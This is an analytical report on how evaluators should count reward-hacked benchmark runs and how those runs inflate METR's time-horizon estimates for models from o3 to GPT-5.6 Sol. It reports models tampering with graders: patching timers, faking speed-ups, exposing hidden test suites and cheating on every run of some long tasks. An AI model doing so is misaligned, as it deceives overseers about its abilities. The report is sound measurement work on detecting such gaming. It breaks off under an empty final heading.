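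If agents submit several versions of their work, an evaluator could grade the last legitimate one. Cole and colleagues could do this in *OWE-Bench*, which saves the code at each submission and grades the final version, but they give zero to a run whose exploit reached the graded work. The last legitimate submission can be hard to identify. In one METR task, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to expose a hidden test suite, and its later submissions could have drawn on what it learned even if their code contained no exploit. The evaluator would therefore have to grade a version submitted before the first exploit.

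A secondary analysis in *InferenceBench* comes closest to this in practice. It rescored each run by the best valid configuration that the agent had measured at any point in its two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 3.89× to 7.77×, and from eighth place to third. The analysis was meant to show whether agents had built fast servers and then broken them, not to deal with cheating. Of the 63 runs that failed, only 11 were flagged for gaming, while 34 did not pass the accuracy check and 18 had server faults. Choosing the best configuration also favours the agent more than choosing the last legitimate one would, since an agent can replace a good version with a worse one by honest mistake.

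### Continuous scores

On a continuous scale, the failure and pass rules differ by the total credit that the gamed runs received, divided by n, rather than by h/n. When METR asked o3 to speed up a kernel, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, according to OpenAI's summary. In some of them it patched the timing calls so that they recorded almost no running time. With that many false values, the average would not measure how well o3 writes kernels.

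In one *InferenceBench* run, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at medium effort subverted the measurement, and its server was recorded as producing 118 million tokens (fragments of words) per second, taking 6.4 nanoseconds for each. The server also passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers out of 500 against a threshold of 121.6.

Suppose the baseline server took 6.4 milliseconds per token, so that the fake registered as a millionfold speed-up. *InferenceBench* averages three runs in each scenario. With the fake counted as 1.00×, the model's published average for that scenario is 3.73× and its overall score is 4.86×. With the fake counted at face value, the scenario average would be about 333,000×. Even though the geometric mean across scenarios greatly dampens this effect, the overall score would be about 84×, or about ten times the top-ranked agent's 8.08×.

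A cap like the one on HCAST scores limits how much a gamed run can raise a model's average, because an impossible result counts no more than a perfect one. Cole and colleagues clip every score to a range from 0%, for the starting solution, to 100%, for their estimate of what is attainable. A capped fake can still raise the average a lot on a hard benchmark. The leading model in *OWE-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, averages 54.6%, so a fake that reached the ceiling would score nearly twice as much as its typical run.

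Another option is to score the speed-up as a pass or fail. In GSO, a benchmark that asks agents to make real software run faster, a solution passes if it preserves correct behaviour and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. A modest faked speed-up that meets this threshold then counts as a pass, just as a millionfold one would, and is harder to notice. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a post about GSO, reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests did not catch.

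### Best-of-k scores

When an evaluator scores each task by its best run, as pass@k does, gaming can add more to the score as the number of runs grows. If each run has a chance g of being a gamed pass, the chance of at least one gamed pass in k runs is 1 − (1 − g)^k. Suppose a model never passes honestly but games 5% of its runs on every task. If gamed runs count as passes, its average score is 5%, its best-of-eight score is 34%, and its best-of-twelve score is 46%. Twelve runs is a realistic number, since OpenAI reported o3's results on hacking challenges as the chance of solving each one within 12 attempts. The effect is smaller if the gaming is concentrated on a few tasks. A model that always games 5% of the tasks and never games the others scores 5% for any k.

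Evaluators can solve this problem by reclassifying gamed runs before choosing the best run for each task. Counting a gamed pass as a failure then gives the same score as deleting it, as long as the task has at least one other run, because the best of the other runs determines the score.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the longest time horizon its tasks could measure by imagining a composite agent that does as well on every task as the best real agent did. The composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, compared with less than three for Codex-Max. METR described the 10-hour figure as significantly biased upward, since it uses the luckiest agent's result on each task, and warned that it might include reward-hacking runs.

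### A precedent in clinical trials

Medical statisticians face a similar choice when something happens to a patient after treatment starts but before its result is measured. For example, the patient might stop taking the drug or take another as well. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), an international guideline, calls this an "intercurrent event". It requires researchers to define the quantity they want to estimate, the estimand, before they design the trial, and to state how the estimand will account for each kind of intercurrent event. Several of the guideline's strategies for handling these events correspond closely to the counting rules for gamed runs.

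Under a composite strategy, researchers count the event as part of the outcome. If a patient stops taking a drug because it is toxic, they may class the treatment as unsuccessful, which the guideline calls "another mode of failure". An evaluator who counts a gamed pass as a failure uses the same reasoning. Under a treatment-policy strategy, researchers use the final measurement whether or not the event occurred, much as an evaluator under the pass rule accepts the grader's result however the model obtained it.

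A hypothetical strategy estimates what the result would have been without the event, as partial credit does when w equals q. The European Medicines Agency requires researchers to specify exactly which hypothetical they mean. For example, "if the patient does not take additional medication" could describe a patient who has no access to the medication or one who does not need it. "If the model had not cheated" is just as ambiguous. It could mean the same model in an environment with the loophole closed, or a model trained differently so that it would leave an open loophole alone, and the two might succeed at different rates. In either case, the evaluator would also have to consider the runs in which the model tried to cheat and failed. Partial credit for gamed passes leaves those runs at zero, even though the model might have passed some of them by working honestly.

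Giving a model credit for its progress before an exploit resembles the guideline's "while on treatment" strategy, in which researchers use only the measurements taken before the event. That strategy needs particular care when the event is more common under one of the treatments being compared, as does partial credit when one model cheats early and often and the other rarely cheats.

Deleting gamed runs is hard to justify by the guideline's standards. Data are missing if a patient withdraws from a trial and nobody can measure the result. When a patient only stops taking the drug, researchers can still measure the result and have to decide what it means. A gamed pass is like this second case, because the evaluator has the whole transcript and the grader's verdict. A run cut short by a server crash is a better candidate for missing data.

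The Agency also warns against comparing treatments using only the patients who did not experience the event, because those patients may differ between groups. Similarly, if two models game different tasks, deleting the gamed runs leaves each model with a different test. One accepted alternative is to study the patients who would have avoided the event under either treatment. For benchmarks, that would mean using the tasks that neither model would game, though an evaluator can only estimate which tasks those are from a limited number of runs.

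Researchers may use different strategies for different events in the same trial, and an evaluator could do the same. For instance, the evaluator might fail any run in which the model tampered with the grader, but accept one in which the model found a published solution if the benchmark is meant to test whether the model can deliver a working result.

The comparison has limits. A patient who recovers after taking an extra drug has still recovered, so the treatment-policy result describes something that matters to patients. The pass rule measures only what the grader accepted, and a kernel that appears fast because the model disabled the timer is useless. The guideline also mainly concerns differences between randomly assigned groups, although its principles extend to single-group trials. A benchmark score usually describes one model, with no control group.

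An evaluator can close the loophole and run the model again from the same starting point, whereas a patient in a clinical trial cannot go back to the first day and take only the assigned drug. Repeated runs let the evaluator estimate how often the model succeeds without the exploit, though they cannot show what would have happened in the original run.

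## Why a few recounted runs can move a time horizon so far

Recounting runs can change an ordinary pass rate by at most the share of runs recounted. That limit doesn't apply to a time horizon, because a few recounted runs on long tasks can change the slope of the fitted curve enough to multiply the estimated horizon.

### From passes to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon method, which uses how long each task takes a person and how often the model passes it.

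For most tasks, METR calculates the human time by averaging the times of successful attempts. RE-Bench is an exception, because people who attempted it were told to get the best result they could, not to finish quickly. Kwa and colleagues therefore gave every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. For tasks with no usable human time, METR relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalyzed METR's data, report that this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite.

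The counting rule enters the calculation only through the model's success rate on each task. The formula that links success to task length is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model passes a task, and t is the time a human takes to complete it. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each model, the fit produces β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When a task's length equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so p is σ(0), or 0.5.

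The formula is easier to work with in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower rates are negative. In these units the curve becomes a straight line,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

so every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by the same amount. The horizon is the length at which the line reaches zero.

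In a March review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that it picks the h and β that make the model's observed success rates most likely, and weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family is a group of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. A task alone in its family has a weight of 1, while a task in a family of 20 has a weight of 0.22. The number of runs of a task does not affect its weight.

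### A two-point example

Suppose a model passes 80% of its runs on 4-hour tasks and honestly passes six of its 20 runs (30%) on 16-hour tasks. A straight line through these two points reaches 50% at about 9.5 hours. Now suppose the model gamed some of the other 14 runs, and the evaluator counts those as passes.

| Passes in 20 runs at 16 hours | Success rate | Log-odds | Fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 50% time horizon |
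| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 30% | −0.85 | 1.12 | 9.5 hours |
| 9 | 45% | −0.20 | 0.79 | 13 hours |
| 12 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 28 hours |
| 14 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.27 | 141 hours |
| 15 | 75% | 1.10 | 0.14 | about 3,200 hours |

The first three gamed passes add less than four hours to the horizon. Going from 12 passes to 14 multiplies the horizon by five, and a 15th pass multiplies it by more than 20. With 16 passes, the line would be flat and never reach 50%.

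With six or nine passes, the 50% point lies between the two task lengths, with results on both sides. With 12 or more, the model passes most of its runs on the longest tasks, so the line reaches 50% only beyond the data. A flatter line reaches it further out. In this example, the number of doublings between 4 hours and the horizon is 2.77 divided by the gap in log-odds between the two points. As the gap shrinks from 2.23 with six passes to 0.54 with 14, the distance grows from 1.2 doublings to 5.1. Converting doublings to hours magnifies the change further.

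Recounting runs on the shorter tasks has a much smaller effect. If the 16-hour rate stays at 30% and the 4-hour rate rises from 80% to 90%, the horizon increases from 9.5 to about 11 hours. No result on the 4-hour tasks could raise the horizon above 16 hours, because the line is already below 50% at 16 hours.

Extra passes on short tasks can even lower the horizon. With 70% success at 16 hours, raising the 4-hour rate from 80% to 90% makes the fitted line steeper, which lowers the horizon from 141 hours to 38. METR found the same effect in real data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When METR replaced all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A strong model that games easy tasks could therefore get a shorter horizon if the evaluator counts those runs as passes.

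A real fit uses many more tasks, and the shorter ones limit how far the fitted line moves. If the example also includes one-hour tasks with 95% success, weighted equally with the other two groups, the recount from 30% to 70% raises the horizon to 50 hours instead of 141, which is still more than five times the starting value of about 9 hours.

### How few long tasks there are

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains 228 tasks: 66 that take a person less than a minute, 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. Only 31 take eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and METR had measured human times for five of those 31. No task is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it began warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

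At six runs per task, the 31 long tasks account for 186 of nearly 1,400 runs. For a model that passes almost everything shorter, these runs largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, and the suite has no tasks beyond that length where failures could pull the curve down. When gamed passes count as passes, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is more than 270 hours, at least nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. By contrast, re-scoring 14 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs lowered its horizon by only about an hour. That model's horizon was under three hours, and the suite has many longer tasks that it could fail.

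A few long tasks can change a time horizon substantially even without gaming, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. METR recalculated its models' horizons using only private tasks, whose instructions and solutions are not public. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, which is entirely public. On four RE-Bench tasks, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded 0–50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time. METR thought these successes looked legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. At six to eight runs per task, the four tasks account for about 24 to 32 runs.

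Six runs on one task also give far less information than single runs on six tasks, because runs on the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of model–task pairs would have all passes or all failures if runs on the same task were independent. The actual figure is 83%. A model can also game a task in every run, as o3 eventually did on one RE-Bench task. When an evaluator counts the gamed runs on such a task as successes instead of failures, its success rate can jump from 0% to 100%.

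### Why deleting runs widens the interval

METR computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much the time horizon would vary with a different selection of tasks. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so one family may appear twice and another not at all. It then does the same for tasks within each family and runs within each task, and fits a new curve to get a time horizon. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these horizons form the interval.

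Deleting gamed runs affects the interval even when some runs of a task remain. A task's weight does not depend on its number of runs, so one remaining run can count as much as six would. The task then enters the fit with a success rate of 0% if that run failed, or 100% if it passed without gaming.

The interval widens much more when every run of a long task disappears. If deletion left long tasks in only two of the suite's 79 families, about 13% of the random draws would contain no long task, and the curve would have to be extrapolated from shorter tasks. If five such families were left, fewer than 1% of the draws would contain no long task.

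In the two-point example, suppose the true success rate at 16 hours is 30%, and the model either always passes or always fails a given task. With ten tasks of that length, the measured rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Two standard errors above 30% is 59%, which puts the upper limit of the horizon at 26 hours. If five of the tasks are deleted, the standard error grows to 20 points, two standard errors above 30% is 71%, and the upper limit rises to about 200 hours.

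The interval narrowed when METR added long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and METR reports that the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The gain did not last, because the next models could pass most of the new tasks. By February 2026, METR (2026) was describing the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12. Cotra adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses, which makes the estimates noisier.

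### How other analysis choices compare

The counting rule is one of several choices that can move a horizon. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalized large values of β and so made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% later, so their horizons were too long. Gamed passes on long tasks flatten the curve in the same way, but much more.

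METR then fitted other curve shapes to the corrected data. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. Curves that allow for such failures tend to give shorter 50% horizons and longer 80% horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that all models share. In one version, they also used item-response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The new curves changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those estimates moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest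 models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

Human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to look that way partly because their lengths were overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post published on the forum LessWrong in November, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and found that it widened their intervals by 14%. It also tested the effect of including failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out.

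| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the penalty on β | Down by up to 20% for recent models | METR |
| Using other curve shapes | Down by up to 35% for recent models | METR |
| Correcting for random error in human times | Down by about 30% for the strongest models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible | METR |
| Including failed human attempts | Up by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
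| Assuming a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |

METR concluded that reasonable modelling choices generally keep a model's estimated time horizon within its confidence interval, and that the selection of tasks matters more. The two estimates for Sol, 11 hours and 270 hours, differ more than 24-fold, which is far more than any change in the table.

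A recount would move a model's time horizon much less if all models shared one β. METR fits a separate β for each model, so gamed passes on long tasks can flatten that model's curve. With a shared β, those passes could only shift the curve to longer tasks. In the two-point example, with β fixed at its value before the recount, success rates of 45%, 60% and 70% at 16 hours give horizons of about 12, 16 and 19 hours instead of 13, 28 and 141.

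There are still good reasons to prefer a shared slope, β. When METR tested its alternatives on task families left out of the fit, the logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope beat the original method on 11 of 12 measures. It would have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12.

Even with a shared β, the gamed passes still double the horizon in the example, and the curve no longer matches the results. It predicts 93% success on the 4-hour tasks, where the model achieved 80%, and 57% on the 16-hour tasks, where the recounted rate is 70%. An evaluator who saw that mismatch would have a reason to recheck the long runs.

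### Which models move

Most errors in human times affect every model at once. If the people METR hired took twice as long as they should have, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the ratios between models and the doubling time are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon for a similar reason, which is that a suite whose tasks happen to be easy for their length raises every model's estimate.

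The choice of people whose times set the task lengths can change time horizons a great deal without affecting the trend. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Using maintainers' times as the standard would make horizons on that work much shorter for every model. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but could not test one possible exception. If METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, the long tasks would appear too short relative to the others, which could change the doubling time.

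Changes to the curve affect models less evenly, mainly moving the estimates for models near the end of the suite. Still, two models with the same results would move by the same amount. Changes to the task suite can also alter the trend. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, often because they were confusing, incorrectly scored or easy to reward-hack. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

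The way an evaluator counts gamed passes affects the time horizons of only the models that have them. Suppose two models have the same honest record as in the two-point example, but one also games eight of its 20 runs on 16-hour tasks. If the evaluator counts gamed passes as failures, both models have a horizon of 9.5 hours. If it counts them as passes, the model that gamed has a horizon of 141 hours, while the other stays at 9.5. The choice therefore changes the ranking, and it also changes the trend if newer models game more or less than older ones.

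At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a 20% correction to a model's horizon equals about six weeks of progress, and the gap between 11 and 270 hours equals roughly 20 months.

### What longer tasks change

The suite that METR introduced in November 2026 addresses the shortage of long tasks. Suppose the model in the two-point example also attempts 64-hour tasks and passes 10% of them. With honest results on the 16-hour tasks, a curve fitted to all three groups crosses 50% at about 10 hours. Recounting the 16-hour pass rate as 70% raises the horizon to about 19 hours, compared with 141 hours when the 64-hour tasks are left out.

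The longer tasks help only if the model fails them or works on them honestly. If it games them too, and its recounted success rate on 64-hour tasks is also 70%, the curve is almost flat again and the horizon is roughly 4,000 hours. Gaming on the longest tasks distorts the horizon most, so evaluators have to protect those tasks most carefully.

Human times are also harder to establish for longer tasks. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the previous suite, and a single attempt at a 64-hour task takes one person more than a week and a half of full-time work. Nguyen and Fithian add that the roughly straight relationship between log time and AI difficulty may not continue beyond 30 hours. There could be another flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in success would produce a large change in the horizon.

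Some of the new tasks are also harder to grade by program. Newsroom America reports that in one task models had to design AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers scored them and judged none useful. A model cannot pass such a task by tampering with a test file or a timer, but it could still mislead the person who reads the result. A recount would then depend on a second human judgement instead of a visible exploit in the code.

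## METR's recounted results, from o3 to the models of late 2026

In November 2025, counting gamed passes as successes instead of failures multiplied METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 1.4. Seven months later, the same change multiplied the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by about 24. OpenAI made both models and METR used much the same method for each, so the larger effect must come from the models' behaviour, the tasks, or both.

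### o3 and GPT-5

METR tested o3 before its release in April 2025 and found gaming in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and about 30% of runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually gamed every run. METR suggested that o3 gamed RE-Bench more because it could read the whole scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR ran them in a different harness.

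METR also searched RE-Bench more thoroughly than HCAST. On HCAST, staff read only the runs flagged by a monitor that METR called crude, so some of the 43-fold difference may reflect hacks that METR missed there.

In 2025, o3 was already trying to game RE-Bench tasks far more often than the rest of the suite. These tasks are among the suite's longest, each counting as eight hours in a time horizon calculation. Many of the attempts failed, however, and so did not affect o3's score.

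METR estimated time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which followed in August 2025, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR gave no credit for successful hacks. At horizons this short, the models still failed many of the suite's tasks, which would have limited the effect of a recount.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published the horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under both rules. Counting the 14 gamed passes from its audit as failures gave an estimate of about 2 hours 45 minutes. Counting them as successes gave 3 hours 48 minutes and raised the upper end of the 95% confidence interval from about 6 hours to 10. The difference of about an hour was more than twice the model's 28-minute improvement over GPT-5.

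METR staff also reviewed failed runs for faulty tasks and found seven that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. They then recalculated the horizon without those tasks, under each counting rule.

| Gamed passes counted as | All tasks | Without the seven faulty tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
| Successes | 3 h 48 min | 5 h 15 min |

METR's report rounds the first figure inconsistently. The 5-hour-15-minute estimate had an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR cautioned that this check was biased because staff looked for faults only in failed runs, so removing tasks was likely to raise the horizon.

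Removing the faulty tasks raised the horizons of both GPT-5 and Codex-Max by about 28%, so the ratio between them did not change. Recounting the 14 runs raised only Codex-Max's horizon. It multiplied that estimate by 1.4 on the full suite and by 1.5 without the faulty tasks, probably because fewer failures then remained to lower the curve.

METR concluded that Codex-Max was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, and that neither the recount nor the removal of tasks changed this. That conclusion is convincing for Codex-Max. METR judged that a model would need a horizon of more than 20 hours to pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research or surviving on its own outside human control, and even 5 hours 15 minutes is far below that.

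The recount matters more for METR's forecast. METR projected the growth of OpenAI's time horizons six months ahead and used a near-worst case, the 97.5th percentile, of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. If that figure rises in proportion to the starting estimate, counting gamed passes as successes raises it to about 19 hours, just under the 20-hour line, and also removing the faulty tasks raises it to about 26 hours. Both adjusted figures are rough, since a consistent recount would also change the past growth rate.

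Besides the forecast, METR relied on its earlier finding that agents usually do worse in messy real-world work than on its benchmark. It also had people score agents' attempts at two software projects, each of which it expected to take a programmer more than 20 hours. Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all ten attempts, as GPT-5 had.

### GPT-5.4 and the ranking against Claude Opus 4.6

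METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its public chart on April 10, 2026. Second-hand accounts give METR's estimate as 5.7 hours with gamed passes counted as failures and 13 hours with them counted as successes, a ratio of 2.3. The 13-hour estimate almost reaches the near-worst case that METR had projected for OpenAI by that month, while the 5.7-hour estimate is well below it. The comparison is inexact because METR had changed its task suite and corrected its fitting program since making the projection.

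The counting rule also affects how GPT-5.4 compares with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of roughly 12 hours. GPT-5.4 has less than half that horizon at 5.7 hours but appears slightly ahead at 13 hours.

But the second comparison counts gamed passes as successes for GPT-5.4 and not for Opus 4.6. A fair ranking under the pass rule would count them for both models. If Opus 4.6 gamed any long tasks successfully, its horizon would then probably be above 12 hours, and GPT-5.4 might still be behind.

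METR explained in its Codex-Max report that the order of two models can be more certain than either model's horizon, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every model in a similar way. It may therefore be possible to rank GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, even though both of GPT-5.4's estimates fall inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra gives for Opus 4.6. But a counting rule that changes only one model's score can change their order.

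The choice of tasks can matter as much as the rule for treating suspected gaming. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 7 hours on private tasks alone. If GPT-5.4's horizon fell by only the 5–10% that most models lost, it would be a little over 5 hours with suspected gaming counted as failure, and most of the gap between the two models would disappear.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, each using a different rule for handling cheating attempts. METR's standard method, which counts them as failures, gave 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

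For Codex-Max, all four estimates fell inside METR's failure-rule interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so that interval alone gave a reasonable idea of how far the counting rule could move the result. For Sol, the 71-hour estimate was above the failure-rule interval, and 270 hours was almost seven times the interval's upper limit.

METR described its counting differently for the two models, which makes their ratios slightly harder to compare. For Codex-Max, it counted "successful reward-hacking runs" as successes. For Sol, it described counting "cheating attempts" as successes, which could include some that the grader had rejected. If so, part of the 24-fold range comes from counting those rejected attempts as successes. The figure that counts cheating as failure could also be slightly too low if METR failed any run in which Sol tried to cheat but then did the work properly.

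Based on other evidence (benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities), METR believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. It did not expect Sol to enable fully automated AI research, and it did not think Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

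The trend counts against the highest estimate more than it supports the lowest. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR's doubling time is 131 days, so a leading model should reach roughly 24 hours by late June. That is inside Sol's failure-rule interval and less than a tenth of 270 hours. However, METR built the trend from horizons that gave gamed passes no credit, so it can predict a new model's score under that rule but not the score if gamed passes counted.

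The developer's benchmark scores are a more independent check. They may include undetected gamed passes, which would make them too high. If Sol still showed no great leap on them, that supports METR's judgement.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

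### Why the range grew

Sol may have gamed more runs than Codex-Max did, or it may have gamed longer tasks. The suite may also have contained very few tasks that Sol could fail, in which case even a small recount would have moved its horizon a long way.

Suppose that, without gaming, a weaker model passes 70% of runs on one-hour tasks and 10% on 16-hour tasks, while a stronger model passes 95% and 45%. Lines through these points, fitted in log-odds as before, give horizons of 2.2 and 13 hours, close to METR's estimates for Codex-Max and Sol when gamed runs count as failures. Suppose each model also passes some runs of the 16-hour tasks by gaming, and these count as successes.

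| Model | Honest horizon | With 10 gamed passes per 100 long runs | With 35 gamed passes per 100 long runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | 2.2 hours | 2.9 hours (1.3 times) | 9.4 hours (4.3 times) |
| Stronger | 13 hours | 20 hours (1.5 times) | about 190 hours (14 times) |

With only 10 gamed passes, the ratio is nearly the same for the weaker and stronger models. For the weaker model, going from 10 to 35 gamed passes raises the ratio from 1.3 to 4.3. A ratio as large as 14 requires both a strong model and many gamed passes on long tasks.

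METR's intervals also suggest that the suite's shortage of long tasks does not fully explain why Sol's horizon was so sensitive to the recount. Under the failure rule, the upper limit of the interval was about five times the lower limit for Codex-Max and eight times for Sol. If the shortage had made Sol's horizon far more sensitive to a few runs, its sampling error should have grown by much more than this. METR had added long tasks between the two evaluations, which would have narrowed Sol's interval, but they would also have made its horizon less sensitive to a recount.

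The suite could only measure horizons up to a limit, though. When METR tested Codex-Max, it did not consider the evaluation saturated. The composite agent it built from the best results had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. By the time it tested Sol, it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable even on the enlarged suite. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

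There is direct evidence that Sol gamed long tasks. When METR discarded its cheating attempts, several of these tasks had no data left, so Sol must have cheated in every run on them. But o3 had also gamed long tasks far more than short ones in 2025, so this pattern did not start with Sol.

Sol probably also gamed more runs overall, given its record rate of detected cheating. But METR did not publish that rate, so nobody can compare it directly with the 14 hacks in Codex-Max's 385 audited runs. Better detection could also explain part of any increase.

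The results for GPT-5.4 fit any of these explanations. Its failure-rule horizon and its ratio both fall between those of Codex-Max and Sol, as we would expect if the ceiling, the amount of gaming, or the concentration of gaming on long tasks had grown steadily. Three models from one developer are too few to distinguish between causes that increased together.

The ceiling therefore cannot be the only cause, and Sol gamed every run of some long tasks. The data don't show how much of the growth came from more gaming overall and how much from which tasks were gamed. To separate the two, METR would need to publish the number of gamed passes on tasks of each length. Recounting Opus 4.6 would also help, because its horizon is close to Sol's. If its estimate barely moved under the pass rule, the difference between the two models would have to come from their gaming, since the tasks are the same.

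### METR's evaluations after Sol

METR's original time horizon chart has no entry for Sol. Nguyen and Fithian note that the last model added, in May 2026, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives that model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. Sol's three estimates would not meet that standard, given how METR described them.

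In its later evaluations of Anthropic's models, METR relied mainly on other evidence. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It added a few of its own tests, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Later that month, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks.

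In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

With this evidence, reviewers can examine a fast training run closely and reject it if the agent broke the rules, and a few accepted hacks can't add hundreds of hours through a fitted curve. But when a conclusion depends heavily on one task, it also depends on reviewers catching any gaming there. If an important run turned out to be gamed, METR would lose much of its own evidence for the model's improvement.

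METR also has less control over the treatment of gaming in the 212 benchmark scores. If Anthropic or the benchmark's creators had accepted every pass from the grader, METR's assessment would reflect that choice. The effect could be large, because Luo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 had cheated on most of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues introduced an updated suite that includes work graded by people. On tasks in which models design AI evaluations, METR calls Opus 5.5's performance "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America. Models from a year earlier were clearly below it. A grader who notices an exploit in such work can refuse credit immediately, so METR has no automatic pass to overturn later. The failure and pass rules then give the same result, but the score depends on what the grader notices and how strict they are.

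METR said in its Sol evaluation that its standard rule for automatically graded runs is to score cheating attempts as failures. It is unclear whether the gap between the horizons measured under that rule and under the pass rule has narrowed since Sol. The longer tasks in the new suite should narrow it for models that fail some of them without cheating. To find out, METR would need to calculate the same model's horizon on the new suite under both rules, ideally for a model that cheats as often as Sol did.

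### The estimates under each rule

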